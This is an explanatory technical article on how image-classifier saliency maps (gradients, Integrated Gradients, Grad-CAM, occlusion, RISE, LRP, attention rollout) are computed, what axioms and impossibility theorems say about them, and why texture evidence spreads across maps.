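# Comparing and interpreting saliency maps across layers and models in image classifiers

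## What a saliency map is and how the main kinds are computed

A saliency map, also called an attribution map, is an array that scores each pixel or region of an image by its importance to a classifier's output. Software usually displays the scores as a heatmap over the image, which people use to check whether the classifier relies on the part of the image they think it should.

Two of the earliest methods for deep networks date from 2013. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded how the classifier's output changed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed a derivative instead. Both papers studied convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply small local filters to an image. Many more methods have followed. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues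 (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, ran 13 saliency methods on eight image models. They report that computer vision is now dominated by vision transformers, which pass information between patches of the image.

### From pixels to a logit

An image classifier is a chain of layers. Zeiler and Fergus's CNN, for example, takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Its first layer slides 96 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels, across the image. Each filter produces a grid of responses, called a feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. The layer then sets negative responses to zero and keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which leaves 96 feature maps of 55 by 55. Four more layers each do much the same to the previous layer's output, and the fifth produces 256 feature maps of 6 by 6.

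Filters in later layers respond to more complicated patterns. Second-layer filters respond to corners and colour edges, third-layer filters to textures such as mesh, fourth-layer filters to things like dog faces, and fifth-layer filters to whole objects. The last few layers turn the remaining 9,216 numbers into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

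The layout of a CNN's feature maps preserves position, since the top-left cell of a map summarises the top-left part of the image. Many CNNs end with global average pooling, which discards this information by averaging each feature map over all its positions.

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector called a token. The standard model ViT-B/16 makes a 14 by 14 grid of tokens from a 224-pixel image. It also adds a class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch. The final layer computes the logits from the class token alone. In every layer, self-attention lets each token take in a weighted average of information from all the others, however far apart they are. A token therefore keeps its position in the grid, but its contents become a mixture of information from many patches. Some newer transformers restrict attention to local windows, drop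 the class token and end in a spatial grid, often 7 by 7.

### Gradients: small changes and contributions

Write $S_c(x)$ for the logit of class $c$ on image $x$, and $x_i$ for a single pixel value. Simonyan and colleagues began with a linear classifier, where the importance of a pixel is simply the size of its weight. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image $x_0$ a linear approximation will do:

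$$S_c(x) \approx w^{T}x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

Their map gives each pixel the largest absolute value of $w$ across its three colour channels. One backward pass through the network computes the whole map. A high score means that a tiny change to the pixel would move the logit a lot, either up or down.

The gradient measures sensitivity, which is easy to mistake for contribution. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a toy model of savings, in which capital after ten years is $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$ for two investments. The gradient is 1.05 for the first and 10 for the second, regardless of the amounts invested. But if an investor puts 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second, the first contributes 1,050 to the final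 sum and the second only 100, so the ranking flips. The gradient is useful for deciding where to invest the next coin, while the product of gradient and input shows how much of the final sum came from each investment.

For images, the product gives the method called gradient times input:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, interpret the gradient times the input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the pixel were set to zero. The estimate goes wrong where the network's response has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a one-input network, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x = 2$, the gradient and its product with the input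 are both zero, although moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline $x'$ to the actual image. The baseline is an input, such as a black image, that represents missing information.

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the one-input example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is ½ and the distance travelled is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the change in the output. In general, the scores over all pixels sum to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, and they advise checking that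 the scores add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$.

### Grad-CAM: feature maps weighted by gradients

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at a layer inside the network, usually the last convolutional one. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, define it in two steps. First average the gradient of the logit over all $Z$ positions of each feature map $A^k$, to get one weight per map. Then add the weighted maps and keep the positive part:

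$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

A high score means that this cell contains active features that raise the logit on average. Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative scores because those cells probably belong to other classes in the image, and report that localisation gets worse without this step.

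Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, remarks that Grad-CAM has no simple theoretical justification of the kind Integrated Gradients has, and that the averaging rule rests on its working in practice. There is one case where the justification is better than that. If the network ends in global average pooling followed by a single linear layer with weights $w_k$, the logit (leaving out its constant term) is

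$$S_c = \sum_k w_k \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}$$

The inner sum on the right is, up to a constant factor, the Grad-CAM map of the last layer before its negative values are set to zero. For these networks, the map divides the logit among the cells. For a vision transformer, practitioners put the patch tokens back in their grid and apply the same formula.

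### Hiding parts of the image

Occlusion needs no gradients. Cover a region with a grey square, run the classifier again, and record the drop:

$$R_{\text{region}} = S_c(x) - S_c(x \text{ with the region covered})$$

Zeiler and Fergus plotted the probability of the correct class for each position of the square. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. With the face covered and the ball still visible, the top label became "tennis ball".

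The map depends on the size of the occluding square. Ancona and colleagues occluded one image with patches of several sizes and got different maps. Only the larger patches produced scores concentrated on the main subject. The method is also slow because it has to run the network once for every position of the square.

RISE, from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hides many regions at once, at random. Its score for pixel $\lambda$ is the expected output over random masks $M$ that leave that pixel visible:

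$$R(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_M\big[f(x \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\big]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier's confidence in the class and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. To build a mask, RISE fills a small grid with zeros and ones at random, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image and shifts it by a random amount. The map is an average of the masks, each weighted by the confidence it produced. Masks that switched single pixels on and off would need far more samples, and their speckle could itself disturb the classifier. A pixel with no influence gets a value of zero in an occlusion map, but in a RISE map it gets roughly the average confidence over the masks, which is usually above zero.

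### Relevance and attention

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, treats the output as a quantity to hand back through the network without loss. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the classifier's output and require the total relevance to stay the same from layer to layer. A basic rule divides the relevance $R_k$ of a unit among its inputs in proportion to what each supplied, which is its activation $a_i$ times the connecting weight $w_{ik}$:

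$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

Suppose a unit has relevance 10 and its three inputs contributed 4, −1 and 2. These sum to 5, so dividing the relevance in proportion gives the inputs 8, −2 and 4. An input's relevance is evidence for the class if it is positive and against the class if it is negative.

Bach and colleagues stress that more than one solution can satisfy the conservation requirement, so LRP is a family of rules. Shrikumar and colleagues and Ancona and colleagues both proved that the basic rule reduces to gradient times input in networks whose only nonlinearity sets negative values to zero, provided the constant terms go into the denominator. Papers can therefore report agreement between these two methods when it was mathematically guaranteed.

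Attention rollout exists only for transformers. In each layer, the attention matrix $W$ records how much weight each token gives to every other. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average it over the parallel attention units of the layer and mix in the identity matrix $I$, because each token also carries its own previous content forward. They then multiply the layers together:

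$$\tilde{A} = A_L A_{L-1}\cdots A_1, \qquad A_l = \tfrac{1}{2}W_l + \tfrac{1}{2}I$$

The row for the class token gives one score per input token, and for an image that means one per patch.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on language models. In a six-layer model that predicts whether a verb is singular or plural, they blanked out each word in turn and measured the effect. These effects had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with raw attention in the top layer and 0.71 with rollout. On a sentiment model, where they compared against input gradients, the correlation for rollout was only 0.13. They advise caution because rollout relies on simplifying assumptions. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) likewise treats rollout as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the model's hidden states evolve.

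Rollout's formula also contains no logit, so the map is the same whichever class one asks about. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) point this out in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, and note that rollout cannot tell evidence for a class from evidence against it. Their method makes the map specific to a class by multiplying an LRP-style relevance by the gradient of the chosen class at each attention layer before combining the layers.

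### Why the maps disagree

| Method | What a high score means | Reference or fill | Finest unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | A tiny change here would move the logit a lot | None | Pixel |
| Gradient times input | Setting this to zero would lower the logit, by a linear estimate | Zero | Pixel |
| Integrated Gradients | This pixel accounts for much of the rise from the baseline's logit | Chosen baseline | Pixel |
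| Grad-CAM | Features that on average raise the logit are active here | None | Feature-map cell |
| Occlusion | Covering this lowers the output | Colour of the square | The square |
| RISE | The output tends to be high when this is visible | Zero | Cell of the random mask |
| LRP | The chosen rule hands much of the output back to this pixel | Depends on the rule | Pixel |
| Attention rollout | Much attention weight leads from here to the class token | None | Patch |

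Since the second column differs from row to row, two maps of the same image can differ without either being a mistake. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of the online textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, gives an example in which a CNN labeled a photograph of a dog behind a book "greyhound". The input gradient marked the dog and some of the area around the book, while Grad-CAM marked only the book. One photograph proves little about either method, but it shows how hard the maps are to interpret when nobody knows which parts of the image the network actually used.

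### Choices made before anyone sees a picture

A saliency map is computed for a chosen target class, usually the predicted one, though any class can be used. Petsiuk and colleagues show a photograph of sheep in which a CNN also detects some evidence for "cow", and the RISE map for "cow" highlights the one black sheep. A smaller choice is whether to use the class's logit or its probability. One reason to prefer the logit is that a change can raise the probability just by lowering the logits of other classes.

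Grad-CAM also requires choosing a layer, and different layers give different maps. The architecture may determine the choice. Nishankar and colleagues used the final feature map for most of their models, but for ViT-B/16 they had to use the input of the last block. The final patch tokens receive no gradient because the model's logits depend only on the class token.

Integrated Gradients scores depend on the choice of baseline. The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero wherever the image matches the baseline, so with a black baseline every black pixel scores zero, regardless of how the network uses it. A baseline of zeros can be black or mid grey depending on the preprocessing, which usually subtracts an average colour from the image and so makes zero a mid grey. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and for which the network's output is near zero.

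The sign of the scores also matters. In an Integrated Gradients map of a retinal photograph, Sundararajan and colleagues found negative scores inside the lesions and positive scores around the edges, and concluded that the network focused on the boundary. Taking absolute values would have turned each lesion into one solid bright patch.

Coarse maps have to be enlarged to the size of the image. A 14 by 14 map has one value for every 16 by 16 block of pixels in a 224 by 224 image, and a 7 by 7 map has one for every 32 by 32 block. Software normally fills the gaps by bilinear interpolation, which blends smoothly between neighbouring values. This step produces the soft contours of a typical Grad-CAM picture, so their exact shape carries no information about the network.

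Min-max scaling comes last. It subtracts the map's smallest score from each score and divides the result by the range, so every map runs from 0 to 1. The example below shows its effect on maps of four regions.

| Scores | After min-max scaling |
|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 |
| 10, 20, 30, 50 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 |
| 5.01, 5.02, 5.03, 5.05 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 |
| −5, 0, 1, 2 | 0, 0.71, 0.86, 1 |
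| The same, absolute values first: 5, 0, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 0.2, 0.4 |

After scaling, the first three maps look identical, even though no region matters much in the first and the scores are a thousand times larger in the second. In the third, all four regions matter almost equally, but scaling turns a difference of less than 1% into a hot spot. In the fourth map, a region with no influence scales to 0.71, which most colour scales would show as fairly important. Taking absolute values before scaling makes the strongest evidence against the class the brightest spot in the picture.

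Nishankar and colleagues take absolute values and then apply min-max scaling to all their maps, so that their metrics depend on where the scores fall and not on their size. This is defensible for that purpose, but the scaled maps can't be used to tell whether a region mattered more in one image than in another. Dividing by the largest absolute value instead leaves zero in place, which preserves the sign of each score but still loses its absolute size. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* presents LRP maps of tissue on a scale from −1 to 1 centred on zero, with red marking evidence for the class and blue marking evidence against it.

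Saliency maps need a colour key because the same colour can mean different things in different maps. One figure by Selvaraju and colleagues shows Grad-CAM and occlusion maps of the same dog and cat, with the evidence for the class in red on the Grad-CAM maps and in blue on the occlusion maps.

### Localised objects and global textures

Recognising the Pomeranian is a localised-object task. Most of the evidence is in the face, and a person can draw a box around it. Deciding whether the cloth in a close-up photograph is knitted or woven is a global texture task, which means the evidence is a repeated pattern or statistic over most of the image, with no single object to locate. The loops or crossings repeat from edge to edge, so any patch a few threads wide supports the answer about as well as any other.

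The distinction depends more on the task than on the network. Zeiler and Fergus trained their CNN to classify objects, but its third layer still responded to mesh patterns. Many real problems fall in between, such as when a texture fills half the frame or a pattern has a defect in one corner.

The standard methods were developed and tested on images of objects. Simonyan et al. expected the pixels with large gradients to correspond to the object's location, and they entered their maps in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, which required drawing boxes around objects. Selvaraju et al. and Petsiuk et al. both used the pointing game, a localisation score that counts a hit when the highest point of the map lands on the object a person has marked. On the photograph of cloth, that person would have to mark the whole frame, so every possible map would score a hit.

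## What mathematics says a saliency map can and cannot show

A hand-drawn box doesn't help judge a map when the evidence fills the whole image. Another approach is to write down properties that every map should have, called axioms, and prove which methods have them. Sundararajan and colleagues chose this approach because every empirical test they could think of mixed together artefacts from altering the image, faults in the model and faults in the saliency method.

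### Three axioms on two pixels

The first axiom, completeness, requires the scores to add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline. Take a classifier whose logit is $f = x_1x_2$, with both pixels at 1 and a baseline of (0, 0), so the logit rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients gives each pixel ½, and these scores add up to 1. Occlusion with zeros gives each pixel 1, because covering either one reduces the logit to 0, so the scores add up to 2 instead. Gradient times input gives the same scores as occlusion.

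Sensitivity requires that if the image and the baseline differ in a single pixel and have different outputs, that pixel gets a non-zero score. Let the logit be $f = \min(x_1, 1) + 0.1x_2$, with image (2, 1) and baseline (0, 1). Only the first pixel changed, and it raised the logit from 0.1 to 1.1. But the function is flat in $x_1$ at 2, so the gradient is (0, 0.1), and only the unchanged pixel gets a non-zero score. Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0). A companion axiom requires a score of zero for any pixel that doesn't affect the function's output.

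Implementation invariance requires identical maps for any two networks that compute the same output on every input, however differently they are built. Sundararajan and colleagues use this pair:

$$f = \max\big(0,\ \max(0,x_1) - 1 - \max(0,x_2)\big)$$
$$g = \max\big(0,\ \max(0,x_1 - 1) - \max(0,x_2)\big)$$

The inner parts differ only when $x_1$ is below 1, where both networks output zero, so the networks are equivalent. At (3, 1) both output 1. With a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on the baseline and passes the differences back through the network. It gives (1.5, −0.5) for $f$ but (2, −1) for $g$. LRP is also sensitive to rewrites of this kind. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that training could produce either version, depending on the initial weights, so two models that behave identically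 could have different maps.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) checked 27 methods against nine axioms in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The table gives their verdicts for eight of them. "Conditional" means the property holds only for some architectures, rules or variants.

| Method | Completeness | Sensitivity | Implementation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | No | No | Yes |
| Gradient times input | Conditional | Conditional | Yes |
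| Integrated Gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepLIFT | Yes | Yes | Conditional |
| LRP | Yes | Conditional | Conditional |
| Grad-CAM | No | Conditional | Conditional |
| Occlusion | No | Yes | Yes |
| RISE | No | Yes | Yes |

Sundararajan and colleagues are stricter on DeepLIFT and LRP, saying that both violate implementation invariance. The pair of networks above shows that DeepLIFT does not satisfy this property in general, so its rating can be "conditional" at best. RISE passes the sensitivity test almost trivially, because nearly all its scores are positive.

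### What the axioms leave undecided

Integrated Gradients satisfies all three axioms, but it can produce different maps for the same input, each correct for its own baseline. Sarpong and Commey return to $f = x_1x_2$ at (1, 1) and move the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0). The scores change from (½, ½) to (0, 1), because now only the second pixel differs from the baseline.

Attribution methods can disagree even when they use the same baseline. A pixel's Shapley value, which the popular method SHAP approximates, is its average effect on the output when pixels are switched from baseline to actual value one at a time, taken over all possible orders. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) with a baseline of zeros, the Shapley values are (½, ½), since changing either pixel alone leaves the output at zero. Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0), since the first pixel is the smaller one all along the path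 from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

The same pixel value can also stand for different shades in different models. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks for handwritten digits that give the same outputs, one with pixels coded from 0 to 1 and the other with the same pixels coded from −1 to 0. Their plain gradient maps are identical. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros give different maps for the two networks, because zero is black in the first coding and white in the second. Integrated Gradients gives matching maps if the baseline is a black image in both. Comparing models with different preprocessing therefore requires choosing one baseline image and converting it to each model's coding.

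All these axioms concern the model, and none guarantees that a highlighted pixel contains information about the class. Suppose the first pixel records a signal plus some glare and the second records only the glare. A good classifier computes $x_1 - x_2$, which cancels the glare, and its gradient is (1, −1). The two pixels get scores of equal size, although the second on its own has no association with the class. Statisticians call the second pixel a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists input gradients, LRP, Integrated Gradients and SHAP among the methods that give importance to suppressors. The map in this example is faithful because the model uses the glare pixel, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that glare is a sign of the class.

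### Why D numbers are not enough

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved that two reasonable requirements for a saliency map conflict. The first is locality, which means that the map depends only on how the network behaves in the immediate neighbourhood of the image. The second is completeness, in a looser sense than before, which means that some fixed rule can recover the logit from the map and the image.

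1. A network whose only nonlinearity sets negative values to zero is piecewise linear. It divides the space of images into regions, and within each region the logit is $f(x) = w^Tx + b$. With $D$ pixel values, that makes $D$ weights and one constant, or $D+1$ numbers.
2. Suppose the map is purely local. Then it is the same for every image in the region, and $w$ and $b$ alone determine it.
3. The map has only $D$ numbers. So there must be two different linear functions, $(w, b)$ and $(w', b')$, that share a map.
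4. Suppose the map is also complete. The rule receives the same map and the same image for both functions, so it returns the same logit for both, at every image in the region.
5. Two linear functions that agree throughout a region have the same weights and the same constant. This contradicts step 3.

Step 3 relies on the unstated assumption that the scores vary continuously with the weights. Without it, one could in principle pack $D+1$ numbers into $D$ by interleaving their digits, though the result would not be useful to look at.

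The simplest case is a pair of logits, $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 + 5$. Both have the gradient (1, 1), so the gradient map does not show the 5. If the map only has to account for the difference from a baseline, the constant cancels whenever the image and the baseline are in the same region. The conflict therefore does not arise in linear models or in networks without constant terms. In an ordinary deep network, the image and the baseline usually lie in different regions, with different constants.

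Completeness thus forces Integrated Gradients to depend on regions far from the image. Srinivas and Fleuret give the example of a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ while both pixels are at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ once both exceed 1. With a baseline of (0, 0):

| Image | Gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (3, 1) | (2.5, 3.5) |
| (2, 2) | (3, 1) | (4, 4) |
| (4, 4) | (3, 1) | (10, 6) |

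In all three images, a small change to the first pixel has three times the effect of the same change to the second. But Integrated Gradients ranks the second pixel higher in the first image, ranks the two equally in the second image, and ranks the first pixel higher in the third. This is because it adds up gradients along the whole path from the baseline to the image, and the second pixel had more effect early in the path.

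For a linear model, a saliency map seems to lose nothing by leaving out the constant, because the constant isn't evidence in the image. But Srinivas and Fleuret argue that every unit in a deep network has its own constant, and that these can't be combined into a single number at the end. Many networks also normalise activations with running averages, which act as further constants. Srinivas and Fleuret found that these were often much larger than the explicit ones.

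Their way out is to score the units as well as the pixels. For networks of this type, the logit splits exactly into two parts:

$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j}$$

where $b_j$ runs over all the constants in the network. The pixel gradients and the unit scores together are both local and complete. Srinivas and Fleuret also add them up into a single picture, called FullGrad, and concede that the picture is subject to the same limit as every other saliency map.

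### Same probabilities, different gradients

A more troubling result for anyone comparing models takes two lines to derive. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function of the image, $g(x)$, to the logit of every class. The softmax cancels it, but the gradient does not:

$$\frac{e^{S_c + g}}{\sum_k e^{S_k + g}} = \frac{e^{g}\,e^{S_c}}{e^{g}\sum_k e^{S_k}} = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$
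$$\nabla_x(S_c + g) = \nabla_x S_c + \nabla_x g$$

Since $g$ can be any function, it can change the map arbitrarily. For example, if a two-class classifier has logits $x_1$ and 0, adding $10x_2$ to both changes the gradient map for the first class from (1, 0) to (1, 10). The second pixel now dominates the map, even though it has no effect on either class's probability.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the trick on VGG19, a CNN trained on ImageNet. In the altered network, heatmaps computed from the logits at the last convolutional layer highlighted the upper left corner, more or less regardless of the class. Heatmaps computed from the probabilities did not change.

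So two models with different logit-gradient maps may still classify every image the same way. Implementation invariance doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to networks that compute the same outputs, and these two compute different logits. Integrated Gradients has the same problem when applied to a logit, because the map of $S_c + g$ is the map of $S_c$ plus the map of $g$. RISE is unaffected because it uses the probability. Occlusion is also unaffected if it records drops in probability.

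A real classifier can acquire such a $g$ during training, because the usual loss depends only on the probabilities and so doesn't penalise a component shared by all the logits. Retrained copies can acquire different ones. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two training runs can in principle end with the same outputs and the same probability gradients but very different logit gradients. How often this happens has to be measured.

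There are two easy precautions. The difference between two logits, $S_a - S_b$, is free of $g$ and asks why the model prefers class $a$ to class $b$. The log probability also works:

$$\nabla_x \log p_c = \nabla_x S_c - \sum_k p_k \nabla_x S_k$$

Adding $g$ to every logit adds $\nabla_x g$ to both the first term and the second, because the probabilities sum to one, so the two cancel. This makes a comparison safer, but Srinivas and Fleuret also show that loss gradients can differ widely between models with similar loss values, much as a fine ripple can make a surface steep while barely changing its height.

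It is odd that logit gradients so often highlight the object if they could look like anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits of an ordinary classifier also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like, and that the gradient reflects this model. In their tests with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, gradients became more structured and explanatory when training brought the implicit model closer to the real distribution of images, and less so when training moved it further away. The training that improved the gradients also reduced accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%. If they are right, a clear gradient map may partly show what is typical of a class, which need not be what distinguishes it from other classes.

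In practice, neither probabilities nor logits work best for every method. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that Grad-CAM and its relatives tended to do better with probabilities and integration methods with logits, while the better output varied for plain gradient methods. A study that compares methods using only one of these outputs may therefore unintentionally favour one family.

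### From a map to a prediction about the model

People usually look at a saliency map to infer something else, such as whether the classifier's prediction would change if a region of the image looked different. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for a large family of methods, such inferences can be no better than guessing.

The theorems assume that the class of models is rich enough to combine any simple behaviour near the image with almost any behaviour further away, a condition neural networks easily meet. They also assume that the saliency method is complete and linear. Linearity means that the map of a sum of models is the sum of their maps. The argument relies on the fact that when a model is a sum of functions of one pixel each, each pixel's score depends only on that pixel's function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are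 both complete and linear.

A small construction shows why the maps fail. Let a pixel have the value 1, with a baseline of 0, and consider two possible responses to it:

$$A(x) = x, \qquad B(x) = \min(1.5x,\ 2 - x)$$

$A$ and $B$ are both 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual value, so completeness requires a score of 1 for each. If the pixel is brightened to 1.1, $A$ rises to 1.1 and $B$ falls to 0.9. With two pixels, adding these responses gives four models: $A+A$, $A+B$, $B+A$ and $B+B$. Every complete and linear method gives all four the map (1, 1), though the models respond to brightening in four different ways.

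Suppose that when the score is 1, a rule for reading such maps gives the answer "brightening this pixel raises the logit" with probability $p$. The rule is then right about $A$ with probability $p$ and right about $B$ with probability $1 - p$. These probabilities sum to one, as they would if the answer were chosen by a coin flip. The general theorems extend this result to other scores and larger changes, and Bilodeau and colleagues apply them to three practical tasks: describing how a model behaves near an input, detecting reliance on spurious features, and finding a change to the input that would alter the decision.

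They propose defining the task first and then testing it directly by running the model. To find out what happens when a pixel is 1.1, one can set it to 1.1 and run the model. If the question covers many possible changes, one can test a random sample of them. When at least 5% of the changes would flip the model's answer, 59 random trials have a less than 5% chance of missing all of them. This is hardly more work than computing Integrated Gradients. Deciding which changes count is harder. It may be simple for a box around a dog, but for a fabric someone has to decide what the same cloth would look like with a different weave.

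### How far the theorems reach

The theorems do not apply to linear models, where the scores and the baseline determine how the output responds to any change. They also do not apply to infinitesimal changes. The input gradient isn't complete, so the theorems don't cover it, and in the example it distinguishes $A$ from $B$, with values of 1 and −1. Bilodeau and colleagues identify conditions under which gradients do answer questions about the model's behaviour. But a function can bend just beyond the point where the gradient is taken. In their experiments on image classifiers, every method they tried, including gradients, performed near chance.

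Those experiments matter because the theorems prove only that misleading models exist in a rich class, and trained networks may not be among them. The theorems also don't apply to Grad-CAM, occlusion and RISE, because these methods are not complete, but that is no evidence that they do better.

The theorems show how little one can infer from a method being complete and linear, as Integrated Gradients is. They do not prove that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable desiderata at once, which is how Sarpong and Commey summarise the result. More usefully, Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between two maps is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline, a path and a way of removing pixels, and they want papers to report these choices.

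*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) extends the negative results from single models to sets of equally good ones. It proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that they carry nearly the same information. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that scores add up. The proof is formalised in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

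The conflict arises even with two neighbouring pixels that are always equal. One model uses only the first, with logit $x_1$, and another uses only the second, with logit $x_2$. The models agree on every real image, but a faithful ranking puts the first pixel on top for one model and the second on top for the other. A ranking that is the same for both models must be wrong about one of them, unless it declares a tie. The paper's worked cases are tree ensembles and sparse linear regression, not image classifiers, but the core argument doesn't depend on the type of model, and neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually very similar. Averaging the scores over many trained models is one way to get a stable answer. Here it gives both pixels ½, which is a fair summary of the two models together but wrong for each, since each uses only one pixel.

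## Why texture evidence spreads across a map, and attribution by scale instead of place

In a close-up of cloth, even pixels that are far apart carry similar information. Many CNNs add up this repeated evidence, so a saliency map of the cloth often has no clear peak.

### A sum over positions

In a network that ends in global average pooling and a single linear layer, as shown earlier for Grad-CAM, the logit of class $c$ is a sum of one contribution per position of the final grid:

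$$S_c = \sum_{i,j} e_{ij}, \qquad e_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}$$

In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) called this grid of contributions a class activation map. It is the forerunner of Grad-CAM.

Because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, shuffling the cells of the final grid while keeping each cell's features together would not change the logit. This remains true if a more complicated classifier follows the pooling, because the averages don't change. But the logit then no longer splits into one contribution per cell.

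Such a network can still use position, because earlier layers can turn it into a feature, for example with a channel that responds to mesh only near the top edge. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) reports that CNNs encode absolute position in their channels and that this information survives the pooling.

The type of pooling also affects how far the evidence spreads. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each feature map, so a few strong cells can produce a high logit and the rest add nothing. Average pooling uses every cell, so training favors finding evidence everywhere. Zhou and colleagues trained the same CNN both ways. The two versions classified about equally well, with the correct label missing from the top five guesses for 13.2% of images with average pooling and 13.9% with max pooling. Average pooling did somewhat better when the network also had to draw a box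 around the object, with an error of 43.0% against 45.3%. On a photograph of cloth, a max-pooled network's map could have a few isolated peaks even though the weave is the same everywhere.

### Two images with the same logit

Suppose the final grid is 7 by 7. In a photograph of an object, four cells contribute 2.45 each and the other 45 contribute nothing, so the logit is 9.8. In a photograph of cloth, all 49 cells contribute between 0.19 and 0.21, and the total is also 9.8. The left grid shows the cloth contributions in hundredths, and the right grid shows them after min-max scaling.

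$$\begin{pmatrix}20&20&19&19&20&20&19\\20&21&21&20&19&20&20\\20&21&21&20&19&19&20\\20&20&20&20&20&20&20\\19&20&20&20&21&20&20\\20&20&19&20&21&21&20\\20&20&20&20&20&20&21\end{pmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}.5&.5&0&0&.5&.5&0\\.5&1&1&.5&0&.5&.5\\.5&1&1&.5&0&0&.5\\.5&.5&.5&.5&.5&.5&.5\\0&.5&.5&.5&1&.5&.5\\.5&.5&0&.5&1&1&.5\\.5&.5&.5&.5&.5&.5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The scaled map has a square hot spot near the top left and an irregular one towards the bottom right. The differences in the map are so small that a slight change in focus or lighting could have caused them. But after interpolation to 224 by 224 pixels, the hot spots would look like two soft blobs, and a person could easily find a thread or a shadow underneath to explain them.

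Now suppose the four active cells of the object image are in the same square near the top left. Both scaled maps then have the same bright square, but it means something different in each.

| | Object image | Cloth image |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Contribution of the bright square | 9.8 (100%) | 0.84 (8.6%) |
| Share of the grid it covers | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| Fewest cells that supply half the logit | 2 | 25 |

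In the cloth image, the square supplies hardly more of the logit than its share of the area. If the other cells kept their contributions, hiding the square would lower the cloth's logit only to 8.96. This small drop matters for tests that remove the highlighted pixels.

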